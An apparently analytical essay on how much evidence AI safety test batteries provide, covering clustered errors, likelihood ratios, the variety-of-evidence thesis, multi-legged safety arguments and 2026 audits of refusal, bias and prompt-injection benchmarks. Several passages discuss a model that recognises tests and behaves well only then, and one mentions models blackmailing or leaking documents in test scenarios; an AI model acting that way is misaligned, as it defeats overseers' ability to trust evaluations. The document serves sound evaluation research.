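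The correction can be far larger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each of its rules. The correlation among questions from the same rule is about 0.9, so thousands of questions give about as much information as 130 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5. Most published scores have come without error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for calculating clustered errors.

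Clustered standard errors are uninformative when a model passes every safety test, because if every score is the same, every difference from the average is zero and so is the standard error. They also assume that the clusters are independent. If every prompt in a battery relies on the same assumption, the whole battery is one cluster, and the formula again gives zero because differences from an average always sum to zero.

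When no prompt produces harm, the effective number of prompts is a rough guide to the strength of the evidence. Kaur's example has 25 prompts in each cluster and a correlation of 0.1, so each prompt counts as about 0.29 of an independent one. If 500 prompts were independent and none produced harm, the likelihood ratio for a harm rate of 0.1% over one of 1% would be 92. With Kaur's clusters, the 500 prompts count as 147, and the ratio falls to about 3.8. Kaur calls this substitution a heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own harm rate drawn from a beta distribution. That model gives a ratio of about 9.3. The two results differ considerably, but both are far below 92.

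If an expert in a red-team exercise sends a hundred prompts and bases each on the answer to the last, Kaur counts them as one trial. An independent repetition would have to start from scratch with a different tester or random seed.

### Kaur's limits on a clean sheet

Rare harms limit what a clean result can show, even if all the prompts are unrelated and the test is sound. In Kaur's earlier example of 520 prompts, a clean result favoured a harm rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% by only about 1.3 to 1 (0.77 in Kaur's inverse form). A model with the higher rate would produce a clean result 59% of the time.

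Kaur calculates how many consecutive harmless answers it takes to multiply the odds in favour of half a given rate by ten.

| Higher harm rate | Prompts needed for a likelihood ratio of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,514 |

Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 prompts, and concludes that if the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a run with no failures can't double the odds. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a run of 100,000 prompts with no failures has a likelihood ratio of about 1.65, which raises a 50% prior to 62%.

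It is hard to distinguish a harm rate from one half as large. A test with no harmful responses is much better at distinguishing rates that differ by more, and it always sets an upper limit on the harm rate. For 520 prompts, that limit is 0.57% at 95% confidence. Kaur argues that a developer should claim only that the rate is below this limit.

Kaur calls the most evidence a result can provide within a fixed budget its "evidential ceiling", which is different from the ceiling of $1/a$. A larger budget or a test that discriminates better raises Kaur's ceiling. A single failed attack with a likelihood ratio of 9, as in the earlier example, provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. Neither change raises $1/a$ if the new tests depend on the same assumption.

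Kaur's results assume that the trials are approximately independent. Positive correlation makes it more likely that no trial shows harm, whatever the harm rate, so tests with related prompts usually need more trials than the table lists. The paper is a preprint, but the mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and easy to check. The harm rates are less secure because Kaur assumes them rather than measuring them for any current model.

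### One policy behind every test

Kaur also considers a model that infers it is being tested and adopts a single strategy for the whole battery of tests. Its safety then affects the results only through its choice of strategy. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that the results can't carry more information about the model's safety than the strategy does. This limit applies to all the results combined, however many tests there are and however much they differ.

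One way to read the six-pass example is to suppose that a model either behaves well in every test or makes no special effort and passes each test half the time. All safe models and a fifth of unsafe ones behave well in every test. If the examiners could observe a model's strategy directly and saw that it behaves well in every test, their likelihood ratio in favour of safety would be 1/0.2 = 5. Test results are only indirect evidence of the strategy, so no set of them can give a higher ratio. If a fraction $a$ of unsafe models behave well in every test, the ceiling is $1/a$, which is a simple case of Kaur's limit.

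The argument doesn't show that the limit is low, and Kaur concedes that it doesn't by itself prove how close the limit is to what tests can achieve. If almost no unsafe model would adopt the strategy of behaving well in every test, observing that strategy would be strong evidence of safety, and a battery of tests could also provide strong evidence. The argument also applies only to evidence controlled by the strategy. Evidence from a test the model fails to recognise, or from internal workings that researchers can study independently of how the model chooses to behave, can take the odds past the limit.

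## Is a varied set of tests always better than repeating one?

After six passes on tests that shared an assumption, a pass on a test without that assumption added far more than a seventh pass of the old kind. This suggests that examiners should vary their tests as much as they can. Philosophers of science call this idea the variety-of-evidence thesis. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier say roughly that, other things being equal, a more diverse set of results supports a hypothesis more strongly. The thesis is usually a good guide, but it has exceptions.

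Claveau and Grenier distinguish two ways a set of tests can vary. The tests can differ in what might make them unreliable, such as when two unrelated graders mark a model's answers. They can also differ in which consequence of the hypothesis they check, such as when one grader marks answers about weapons and then answers about self-harm.

### Why variety should help

The philosophers John Earman, Allan Franklin and Colin Howson attribute the value of varied tests to the lower correlation between their results. Once a model has passed a test, it is expected to pass a similar one, so a second pass adds little evidence. Suppose a safe model always passes, and an unsafe one passes a first test half the time. Suppose also that an unsafe model that has passed once will pass a repeat of the test 90% of the time, but a very different test only 50% of the time. If the odds that the model is safe start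 even, the first pass raises them to 2 to 1. A second pass raises them to about 2.2 to 1 if the test is a repeat, and to 4 to 1 if it is very different.

If the hypothesis $H$ entails both results, then

$$P(H\mid E_1\wedge E_2)=\frac{P(H)}{P(E_1)\,P(E_2\mid E_1)}$$

The second result raises the probability of $H$ more if it was less probable given the first. After the first pass in the example, examiners should give the model a 97% chance of passing the repeat and an 83% chance of passing the different test.

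Paul Horwich instead holds that variety is valuable because varied results rule out more rival hypotheses. For instance, a few dozen long conversations might rule out a hypothesis that no number of single-message tests could.

Andrew Wayne objected that such accounts are incomplete at best. One difficulty for the correlation account is that results can be correlated because the hypothesis, if true, would produce all of them, as in the battery of six independent tests. Correlation between results among unsafe models is what weakens the evidence.

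Branden Fitelson replied that Wayne had read Horwich uncharitably, though even a charitable version of Horwich's account didn't fully satisfy him. Counting the rival hypotheses that a set of results eliminates isn't enough to judge how strongly the results support safety, because a safe model may also be less likely to pass a varied set of tests than a uniform one.

### Two passes from one instrument or from two

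A different kind of problem comes from Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. They consider an instrument that works with probability $r$. If it doesn't work, it gives a pass with probability $a$, whatever the truth. (This $a$ is not the $a$ of the previous section, which was the share of unsafe cases in which a shared assumption fails.)

They compare two passes from one instrument with one pass from each of two independent instruments. In the simplest version, a working instrument passes every safe model and fails every unsafe one. An unsafe model can then pass twice on one instrument only if the instrument is broken and happens to give two passes, so the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is

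$$\frac{r+(1-r)a^2}{(1-r)a^2}=1+\frac{r}{(1-r)a^2}$$

With two instruments, each pass has a likelihood ratio of $1+\frac{r}{(1-r)a}$, and independence allows us to square it.

If $r$ and $a$ are both 0.5, two passes from one instrument give a ratio of 5, and one pass from each of two instruments gives 9, so variety is better, as expected. But if $r=0.1$ and $a=0.2$, repeating one instrument is better, with a ratio of 3.8 compared with only 2.4 for two instruments.

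To find out when this reversal happens, we expand the square and subtract 1 from both sides. One instrument does better if

$$\frac{r}{(1-r)a^2}>\frac{2r}{(1-r)a}+\frac{r^2}{(1-r)^2a^2}$$

Multiplying both sides by $(1-r)^2a^2/r$ and rearranging gives

$$(1-r)(1-2a)>r$$

This is equivalent to $(1-r)(1-a)>\tfrac12$, which means the probability that the instrument is broken and will report a failure must be more than one half. So two passes can't favour a single instrument if either $r$ or $a$ is 0.5 or more. Bovens and Hartmann show that the same condition applies for any prior, and also when the instrument checks only an imperfect sign of the hypothesis.

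The reversal happens because getting the same result twice from one instrument can be evidence that it works. In the second example, a broken instrument gives two passes only 4% of the time. If the model is as likely to be safe as unsafe beforehand, two passes raise the probability that the instrument works from 10% to 58%. After one pass from each of two instruments, the probability that at least one works is only 42%. A pass from a working instrument means the model is safe, while passes from broken instruments leave the probability of safety at 50%. The probability of safety is therefore 79% with one instrument and 71% with two.

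Over a longer series the difference can be very large. Six passes from that one instrument give odds of about 1,700 to 1, whereas one pass from each of six instruments gives 14 to 1. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) also prove results about large numbers of passes. In the simple version here, repeating a single instrument eventually gives higher odds than using a different one each time whenever $(1-r)(1-a)>r$, which can be true even if $a$ is above 0.5. With $r=0.3$ and $a=0.5$, two passes give higher odds if they come from different instruments, but 20 passes give higher odds if they all come from one.

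### What does a broken safety test do?

Most safety tests are designed to detect harm, so a test that doesn't work will usually find none. A grader that can't recognise a harmful answer marks it as harmless. A prompt meant to provoke bad behaviour fails and gets a polite reply, and a tool that crashes leaves the model unable to do damage. These are reasons to expect a high $a$, not measurements of it. With $r=0.5$ and $a=0.9$, two passes on one test have a likelihood ratio of 2.2, compared with 4.5 for one pass on each of two independent tests.

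The value of $a$ would be low if a pass required something to happen. Suppose examiners plant a mistake in a model's work and pass the model only if it reports the mistake. If their software breaks and loses the report, the model fails. The value of $a$ would also be low if a faulty grader would mark almost everything as harmful, and a pass would then be some evidence that the grader was working. But for two passes, the reversal also requires that the test is more likely to be broken than working. Examiners who thought a test was probably broken would do better to repair it, or to try it on a model they know to be unsafe, than to run it again.

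Bovens and Hartmann also assume that a broken instrument gives an independent random answer each time. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) criticises this assumption and instead treats unreliable sources as systematically biased. On this view, a broken instrument always gives the same answer to a question, so a second pass from it on that question adds no evidence. The table gives likelihood ratios for two passes under each assumption.

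| Chance that a test works ($r$) | Chance that a broken test gives a pass ($a$) | Same test twice, broken tests random | Same test twice, broken tests stuck | Two independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.5 |

When broken tests are stuck on one answer, two independent tests are better than one test repeated in every row. Claveau and Grenier prove that this holds for all values of $r$ and $a$. The assumption that broken tests are stuck also fits safety tests better, since a grader that doesn't recognise a recipe for a nerve agent is unlikely to recognise it on a second reading.

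Real instruments probably fall between these extremes. Osimani and Landes, in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, allow for reliable instruments that make random errors and for biased ones that don't always give the same answer. They still find exceptions to the thesis, but many fewer. The thesis holds in most realistic cases, where biased instruments are very biased. They trace the exceptions to the ratio of false to true positives for the two kinds of instrument.

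A short calculation shows why this matters for safety tests. Let $t$ be the probability that a safe model passes a test and $f$ the probability that an unsafe model does. Each has one value if the test works and another if it is broken. Write $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over those two possibilities. If repeated results are independent once it is given whether the test works, repeating one test beats using two when

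$$\frac{\mathbb{E}(t^2)}{\mathbb{E}(t)^2}>\frac{\mathbb{E}(f^2)}{\mathbb{E}(f)^2}$$

Each side measures how much a pass rate varies between working and broken tests, relative to its average. Safe models pass most safety tests whether or not the tests work, so the left side is close to 1, its minimum. Unsafe models pass much more often when a test is broken, so the right side is larger, and two independent tests are better than repeating one. If safe models always pass, independent tests are better for any number of passes.

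### Different questions, same instrument

So far, both tests have checked the same consequence of a hypothesis. The case for variety is weaker when examiners use one instrument to check different consequences. Bovens and Hartmann found that passing a second test can then *lower* the probability that the hypothesis is true. Claveau and Grenier find the same when the instrument may be biased, even if it probably works.

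This example about honesty uses one of their sets of figures. Suppose a model is as likely to be honest as dishonest. An honest model confesses unprompted to a planted mistake 33% of the time, and a dishonest one 1% of the time. The software that detects these confessions has a 75% chance of working. If it doesn't work, it always reports the same result, which has a 33% chance of being "confessed" and a 67% chance of being "didn't confess".

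The software admits to a planted mistake, which raises the probability that it is honest from 50% to 79%. The examiners then plant a different mistake, and the software admits to that one too, but the probability falls to 67%. If they had repeated the first test instead, the probability would have stayed at 79%.

The second report is bad news because even an honest model would probably have kept quiet about the second mistake. Two reported confessions in a row are easier to explain if the software is stuck on "confessed", and the probability of that rises from 8% at the start to 39% after one report and 67% after two.

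Varied tests can't do worse than a repeated test when a safe model is almost certain to pass each one. Let $p$ be the probability that a consequence holds if the hypothesis is true, and $q$ the probability that it holds if the hypothesis is false. In Claveau and Grenier's comparison, checking two independent consequences can be worse than checking one twice only if $p+q<1$. In the example, $p+q$ is 0.34. A safe model passes a refusal benchmark nearly every time, so $p$ is close to 1 and even a small $q$ brings the sum to 1.

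There are more exceptions when tests are partly independent, as most real tests are. Claveau found earlier that making biased sources more independent could weaken their support, but only if they were at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Claveau and Grenier find that when the sources also check different consequences, this can happen however reliable they are. Making the consequences slightly more varied fails to strengthen the support in about 28% of the combinations of values they consider. The frequency in practice could differ, because some combinations may be much more common than others. The results for partial independence come mostly from numerical searches, without proofs. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb.

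### Arguments with two legs

Safety engineers apply the same idea to whole arguments. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) studies two-legged arguments, in which two bodies of evidence, each with its own assumptions, support the same claim. Engineers used such an argument for the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

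One leg of a safety argument might be a run of 4,603 tests without a failure. This supports 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided that the tests are like real use. Suppose the engineers are only 99% sure that they are, and cautiously treat the claim as false if they aren't. Their doubt about the claim then roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. Running more tests can't reduce that doubt below 1%, because all the tests depend on the same assumption.

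A second leg can reduce the doubt that comes from assumptions. Suppose each of two legs would leave 10% doubt even if its assumption were true, and each assumption has a 10% chance of being false. One leg alone gives 81% confidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood calculate that two legs give 85.5% if there is a 5% chance that both assumptions are false, and 89.1% if there is a 1% chance. If the assumptions always fail together, the second leg adds nothing and confidence stays at 81%. (They present these figures as a special case in which the assumptions are never both true, which is impossible if each is 90% likely to be true. But the figures also follow if one simply treats two sound legs as no more convincing than one.)

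Legs of different kinds can help more. Suppose the second leg is a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification, and the only doubt is a 10% chance that the specification is wrong. The proof alone gives 90% confidence. Adding the tests raises this to 98.1% if the two assumptions are independent, but Bloomfield and Littlewood don't expect them to be. Engineers who discover that their tests were unrepresentative learn that they understand the system less well than they thought, so they should trust their specification less too. Independent people can also share a fault. For more than a century, physicists who measured constants such as the speed of light overestimated the accuracy of their results, despite the diversity of their community.

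*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The part it examines concerns misuse for hacking and works only if several claims are all true, which makes high confidence hard to reach. The paper suggests that several diverse arguments for the same claim might give more confidence, but leaves this to further work.

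### A second leg that lowers confidence

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models a testing leg and a proof leg in more detail. The testing leg depends on an oracle, which decides whether each output is correct, much as a grader does for an AI model. The proof leg depends on the specification. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that a faulty oracle never reports a failure and that any system will pass verification against a faulty specification. In one of their examples, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together leave 4.5%.

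In another example the second leg does harm. The claim is again that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim | Probability that the specification is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 0.03% |
| Successful proof | 96.6% | 3.9% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| Both | 96.7% | 3.7% |

Each leg raises confidence on its own, yet adding the proof to the tests increases the doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%.

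This happens because the engineers start out almost certain that the specification is right, but think there is only about a 1% chance that the system is perfect. If the specification is right, an imperfect system will hardly ever pass verification. A successful proof is therefore very unlikely with a right specification, but guaranteed with a wrong one, so it makes a wrong specification more than 100 times as likely as before.

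On its own, the proof still raises confidence, because it practically removes the initial 20% doubt about whether the system is reliable and introduces a smaller doubt about the specification. When the proof comes after the tests, which have already removed most of that 20%, its main effect is to introduce doubt about the specification. In this example, a wrong specification almost always goes with a faulty oracle, which would have passed all 10,006 tests anyway.

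Littlewood and Wright put more emphasis on another effect, in which a long run of clean tests makes the oracle, and with it the specification, more suspect. By their own figures, this effect seems to matter much less here, since the tests raise the probability of a wrong specification only from 0.034% to 0.042%. They concede that some of the starting beliefs look unrealistic and take no position on whether real experts would ever hold beliefs that produce such a result.

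Less peculiar beliefs can have the same effect in a battery of safety evaluations. The shared grader from the earlier example has a 20% chance of being broken, in which case it passes everything. After six passes, the probability that the model is safe is 82.5%. The examiners then use the same grader for a much harder test, which requires a perfect score on thousands of borderline requests. If the grader works, a safe model has a 5% chance of a perfect score and an unsafe model has no chance.

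The model gets a perfect score. Without the six passes, that score would have raised the probability of safety from 50% to 54.5%. After them, it lowers the probability from 82.5% to 54.5%, because the chance that the grader is broken rises from 33% to 91%.

If the examiners had used a separate grader for the hard test, with an independent 20% chance of being broken, the same perfect score would have raised the probability of safety from 82.5% to 85%. On Keynes's view, the score adds weight with either grader.

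## Do existing safety benchmarks measure the same thing?

Examiners who want varied tests usually have to rely on the tests' names. If a battery has five benchmarks labelled "refusal" and one labelled "bias", only the bias benchmark seems to add variety. In 2026 several groups tested such labels by running many models on many benchmarks and comparing the results.

Most of them used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two benchmarks rank the same models. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

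### Fifty-six benchmarks and their labels

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety. They gave each benchmark one of 11 labels, based on what its designers said it measured. They then dropped four benchmarks on which the best models scored hardly better than the median one, and four more whose scores mostly reflected whether a model had answered in the expected format.

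Capability benchmarks with the same label tended to rank the models similarly. Safety benchmarks with the same label agreed much less, with an average correlation 0.29 lower. Within refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising harmful text), many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near zero or negative, so a model's rank on one refusal benchmark was often a poor guide to its rank on another.

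Desai and colleagues found the same pattern in individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they tested whether one underlying score per model or a separate score for each benchmark better predicted answers they had held back. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, using separate scores for benchmarks with the same label improved prediction by 0.012 for capability benchmarks and 0.032 for safety benchmarks. Both gains are small, but two safety benchmarks that share a label evidently have less in common than two capability benchmarks that share one.

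Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with other reasoning benchmarks, so these two capability labels may not refer to different abilities.

A benchmark's format often predicted its agreement with other benchmarks better than its label did. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension or refusal in three formats: multiple choice, short answers that must match a key, and free answers judged by a language model. Sharing a format was associated with a larger increase in correlation (0.275) than sharing a label (0.138). When they distinguished only between judged benchmarks and the rest, format had an even larger effect and label had none. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark was grouped with the other multiple-choice tests, far from the refusal benchmarks that ask for a written reply.

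This could mean that the judges share a fault, which would be a shared assumption of the kind that limits a battery, or that writing a refusal and choosing the letter of the safe option are different skills. Desai and colleagues rescored four of the judged benchmarks with another judge and got nearly the same results, so the effect doesn't come from a quirk of their usual judge, but both judges could still have the same fault.

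Some benchmarks may be mislabeled. BBQ is a well-known test of social bias and often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Rankings of models by accuracy on BBQ agreed more with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks.

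Many of the 53 models are small or old, but the gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was larger among the newer models. When Desai and colleagues split the models by release date, at October 2024, the gap was 0.38 for the newer half and 0.21 for the older half. They don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. "Refusal" may cover several different things, and two benchmarks can disagree because each correctly measures a different one.

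### Twelve models on four agent benchmarks

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, compared benchmarks for agents (models that use tools). They tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on four benchmarks:

- AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks;
- AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which both test resistance to prompt injection;
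- ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break ethical or legal constraints under pressure to meet a target.

They summarised the agreement with Kendall's $W$. Suppose $m$ benchmarks each rank $n$ models. Let $R_i$ be the sum of model $i$'s ranks and $\bar R$ the average of these sums. Then, ignoring ties,

$$W=\frac{12\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

If all the benchmarks give the same order, the sums are as far apart as possible and $W$ is 1. If high ranks on one benchmark cancel low ranks on another, the sums are all equal and $W$ is 0.

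Li and colleagues report a $W$ of 0.10 ($p$ = 0.94), meaning that unrelated rankings would show at least this much agreement 94% of the time. Four unrelated rankings have an average $W$ of 0.25, so the benchmarks agreed less than expected by chance. A $W$ of 0.10 corresponds to an average rank correlation of −0.2 between pairs of benchmarks.

This number is unreliable for two reasons. It covers only the 11 models that completed all four benchmarks, and ten of those had an attack success rate of 0% on InjecAgent, while the other had 2%. With scores this similar, we can't tell whether InjecAgent ranks the models in the same order as the other benchmarks.

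The AgentDojo results are also odd. Attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and least often, at 40%, against Grok 4.20, which was the least safe model on both AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) found that standard AgentDojo attacks succeeded no more than about 6% of the time against any of seven models, including the later Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which used a different injection test, found that attacks succeeded 9.5% to 12.5% of the time against Opus 4.6 but 58% to 59% of the time against GPT-5.4. The 100% figure for Opus 4.6 is therefore hard to believe, while the one for GPT-5.4 is less clearly wrong.

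One possible explanation is that the AgentDojo column is reversed. Li and colleagues calculated attack success as one minus a "security" score. If that score already counted successful attacks, the subtraction would have reversed the column. Nobody has shown that this happened. Recalculating $W$ from their published rounded scores, with the usual correction for ties, gives about 0.19 with the column as published and about 0.56 with it flipped back. The second figure would be fairly strong evidence that the benchmarks agree ($p$ ≈ 0.01).

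Li and colleagues think the scores are genuine, because very capable agents may follow every instruction they meet, including an attacker's. They also point out that models ranked similarly across AgentDojo's main settings, such as banking and travel. But reversing the scores in every setting would leave those correlations unchanged, so they can't show whether the scores are genuine.

### A trade-off that disappeared

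*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison, with 18 models from 2024 and 2025 run on three agent benchmarks. Two are again InjecAgent and AgentHarm. In the third, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each record is safe. The table gives the results for four of the models, with higher scores meaning safer.

| Model | R-Judge: share of safe records judged safe | InjecAgent: resistance to injection | AgentHarm: avoidance of harmful tasks |
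|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B had the best score of all 18 models on AgentHarm and the worst on R-Judge. Its AgentHarm score may overstate its safety, because an agent that tries to do a harmful task and fails counts as safe.

Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm across 18 models (+0.02). Among their first seven models the correlation was −0.64, and they thought at the time that models better at recognising safe behaviour were also more likely to do harm. When they drew seven of the 18 models at random, the correlation was at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time, which is roughly what unrelated rankings would give.

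If two rankings are unrelated, the standard deviation of their rank correlation is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.41 for seven models, 0.24 for 18 and 0.14 for 53. Even the result for 18 models is unstable, since leaving out one company's models could put it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39. A correlation of +0.02 therefore doesn't prove that the two benchmarks are unrelated.

Part of the disagreement depends on how a benchmark turns answers into a score. R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. If a fraction $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, a model that calls everything unsafe gets an F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. For R-Judge $\pi$ is 0.527, so this model would score 0.690, better than five of the 21 real models that gave usable answers. It would score zero if the measure were instead the share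 of safe records judged safe.

Refusal benchmarks can reward blanket caution, while over-refusal benchmarks penalise models for declining harmless requests. A model that refuses everything would come top on the first kind and bottom on the second. Desai and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.42 between the two kinds, and this disagreement is a sign that the benchmarks work as their designers intended.

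### When benchmarks overlap

Benchmarks can agree with one another. In *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) studied 12 benchmarks of the spatial skills that robots need, such as judging distance or pointing to an object. They collected scores for 51 models, filling gaps in the published results with 159 runs of their own. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.49. Two pairs were near duplicates, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.86.

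This kind of overlap distorts an average. The second pair consists of two pointing benchmarks, so pointing gets two twelfths of the total weight while reasoning about video gets one twelfth. Navasardyan and Davtyan replaced each near-duplicate pair with its mean and recalculated the overall ranking. This moved 22 of the 51 models by at least three places. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 fell eight places, and GPT-4o rose nine. The change shows how far a model's rank can depend on what a suite happens to measure twice, though they don't claim that the new order is the right one, since merging the pairs is also a choice. A single safety score that averaged five refusal lists and one injection test would overweight refusal in the same way.

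Navasardyan and Davtyan also looked for a smaller set of benchmarks that would give nearly the same information. They added benchmarks one at a time, preferring those that spread the models out and that the ones already chosen couldn't predict. Four benchmarks kept 78.5% of the value of all 12 on this measure. They acknowledge that a benchmark the others can't predict may only be noisy, though this method would still rate it as valuable.

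### Safety scores and general capability

Much of the overlap between the spatial benchmarks comes from general ability. When Navasardyan and Davtyan controlled for scores on nine other vision-language benchmarks, the average correlation between the spatial benchmarks fell from 0.49 to 0.25.

Richard Ren and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that model rankings on many safety benchmarks closely follow a general capability score. A developer could then present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

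The 2026 audits support this for some benchmarks but not for safety benchmarks in general. In the data from Desai and colleagues, benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlate slightly more strongly, in absolute value, with capability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety benchmark. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability is strongly negative, so more capable models look less safe.

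A benchmark's scoring method can produce such a result. WMDP, which belongs to the unsafe-behaviour group, consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that would help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. A low score counts as safe. Desai and colleagues treated refusals as wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions. A low score can therefore come from ignorance or from refusal, as in the earlier nerve agent example.

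Wang and colleagues measured capability with two exams, MMLU and GPQA, and found that its correlation with safety scores depends on the safety metric. Across 20 models, R-Judge's F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of safe records judged safe had a correlation of only 0.16, down from 0.85 in their first nine models. More capable models also tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone or leak documents. The correlation between capability and safe behaviour was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 in a larger group of 40, and the data don't show whether the change is more than chance.

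### Agreement in scores and agreement in errors

The formula for the effective number of tests, which can be used to judge how much evidence a battery provides, requires the correlation between the tests' *errors*. These studies instead measure the correlation between models' *scores*. For the 12 spatial benchmarks, entering the average score correlation of 0.49 into the formula gives 1.9 independent tests, but this does not establish how much evidence the benchmarks provide.

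Two benchmarks' scores can agree because both are accurate, as in the battery of six independent tests. They can also disagree because the benchmarks measure different harms, even if both would give the same model a misleading score. In the made-up table of four models and three benchmarks, benchmarks A and C measure harmful help with weapons, and B measures harmful help with hacking. Model 4 behaves better whenever it recognises a test, and only C's prompts are realistic enough that it doesn't recognise them as a test.

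| Model | Weapons: rate in use | Benchmark A (weapons) | Benchmark C (weapons, realistic) | Hacking: rate in use | Benchmark B (hacking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 3% | 3% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 24% | 4% | 24% | 23% | 3% |

A and B both understate model 4's harm rate by 20 percentage points, although their rank correlation of 0 makes them look like very different tests. If developers fail any model with a measured harm rate above 5%, model 4 passes both. The rank correlation between A and C is 1, because model 4 comes last on both, but C detects the harm that A misses. Someone cutting tests to save money who looked only at the rankings would drop C as a duplicate of A and keep B.

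In general, a benchmark score is the true harm rate plus an error. Write $T_A$ and $T_B$ for the true rates that two benchmarks are meant to measure, and $e_A$ and $e_B$ for their errors. If the errors are unrelated to the true rates, the covariance of the scores (the quantity that a correlation rescales) is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)=\mathrm{Cov}(T_A,T_B)+\mathrm{Cov}(e_A,e_B)$$

The audits estimate something like the left-hand side, and we can't tell from that how much each term on the right contributes. The made-up case is worse still, because the model with the highest true rates also has the largest errors. This adds further terms, which in this case happen to bring the total to exactly zero.

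Examiners making a release decision usually have one model, whose true harm rate is fixed but unknown. They need to know how likely that model is to pass the second test if it is unsafe and has passed the first. Most of the correlation in these studies comes from differences between models, which don't affect that probability.

Correlations are also least informative about passes, which make up most of the results in a battery of evaluations. A correlation can only be measured when models' scores differ. Desai and colleagues had to leave out benchmarks on which most models did about equally well, and InjecAgent could hardly separate the models in the study by Li and colleagues. If ten models all have an attack success rate of 0%, their scores can't show whether all ten are safe or the benchmark misses the same weakness in each of them.

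### What low agreement means for a battery

When two safety benchmarks disagree, they may be measuring different harms. Including both then lets a battery cover more harms, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence for any one claim. If a refusal benchmark and an injection benchmark test unrelated things, a pass on each supports a different hypothesis, so their likelihood ratios shouldn't be multiplied as if both supported the same one. Passing several such benchmarks can also leave considerable doubt about general safety. If a developer is 95% sure that a model is free of each of ten unrelated harms, the probability that it is free of all ten is only about 60%.

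This explanation would be stronger if each benchmark agreed with another that measures the same harm by different means. Wang and colleagues found that, after adjusting for capability, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on a separate test of whether jailbreaks get a model to comply with harmful requests. The estimate is rough, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97, but it is some evidence that AgentHarm measures willingness to help with harm, even though it disagrees with R-Judge.

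Noise can also make benchmarks disagree. Random error pulls a correlation towards zero, and the observed correlation is approximately the true one multiplied by $\sqrt{r_1r_2}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reliabilities of the two benchmarks (how well each would agree with a fresh version of itself). Wang and colleagues estimated reliability by splitting each benchmark's items into halves and comparing the rankings. They got 0.99 for the share of R-Judge's safe records that a model judged safe and 0.96 for AgentHarm, so noise from the choice of items would shrink a correlation by only about 2.5%, which is too little to reduce a strong correlation to 0.02. However, they ran each model only once, and Larsen found that models don't always give the same answer when a request is repeated. Repeated runs of the whole benchmark would show how much of the disagreement comes from this variation.

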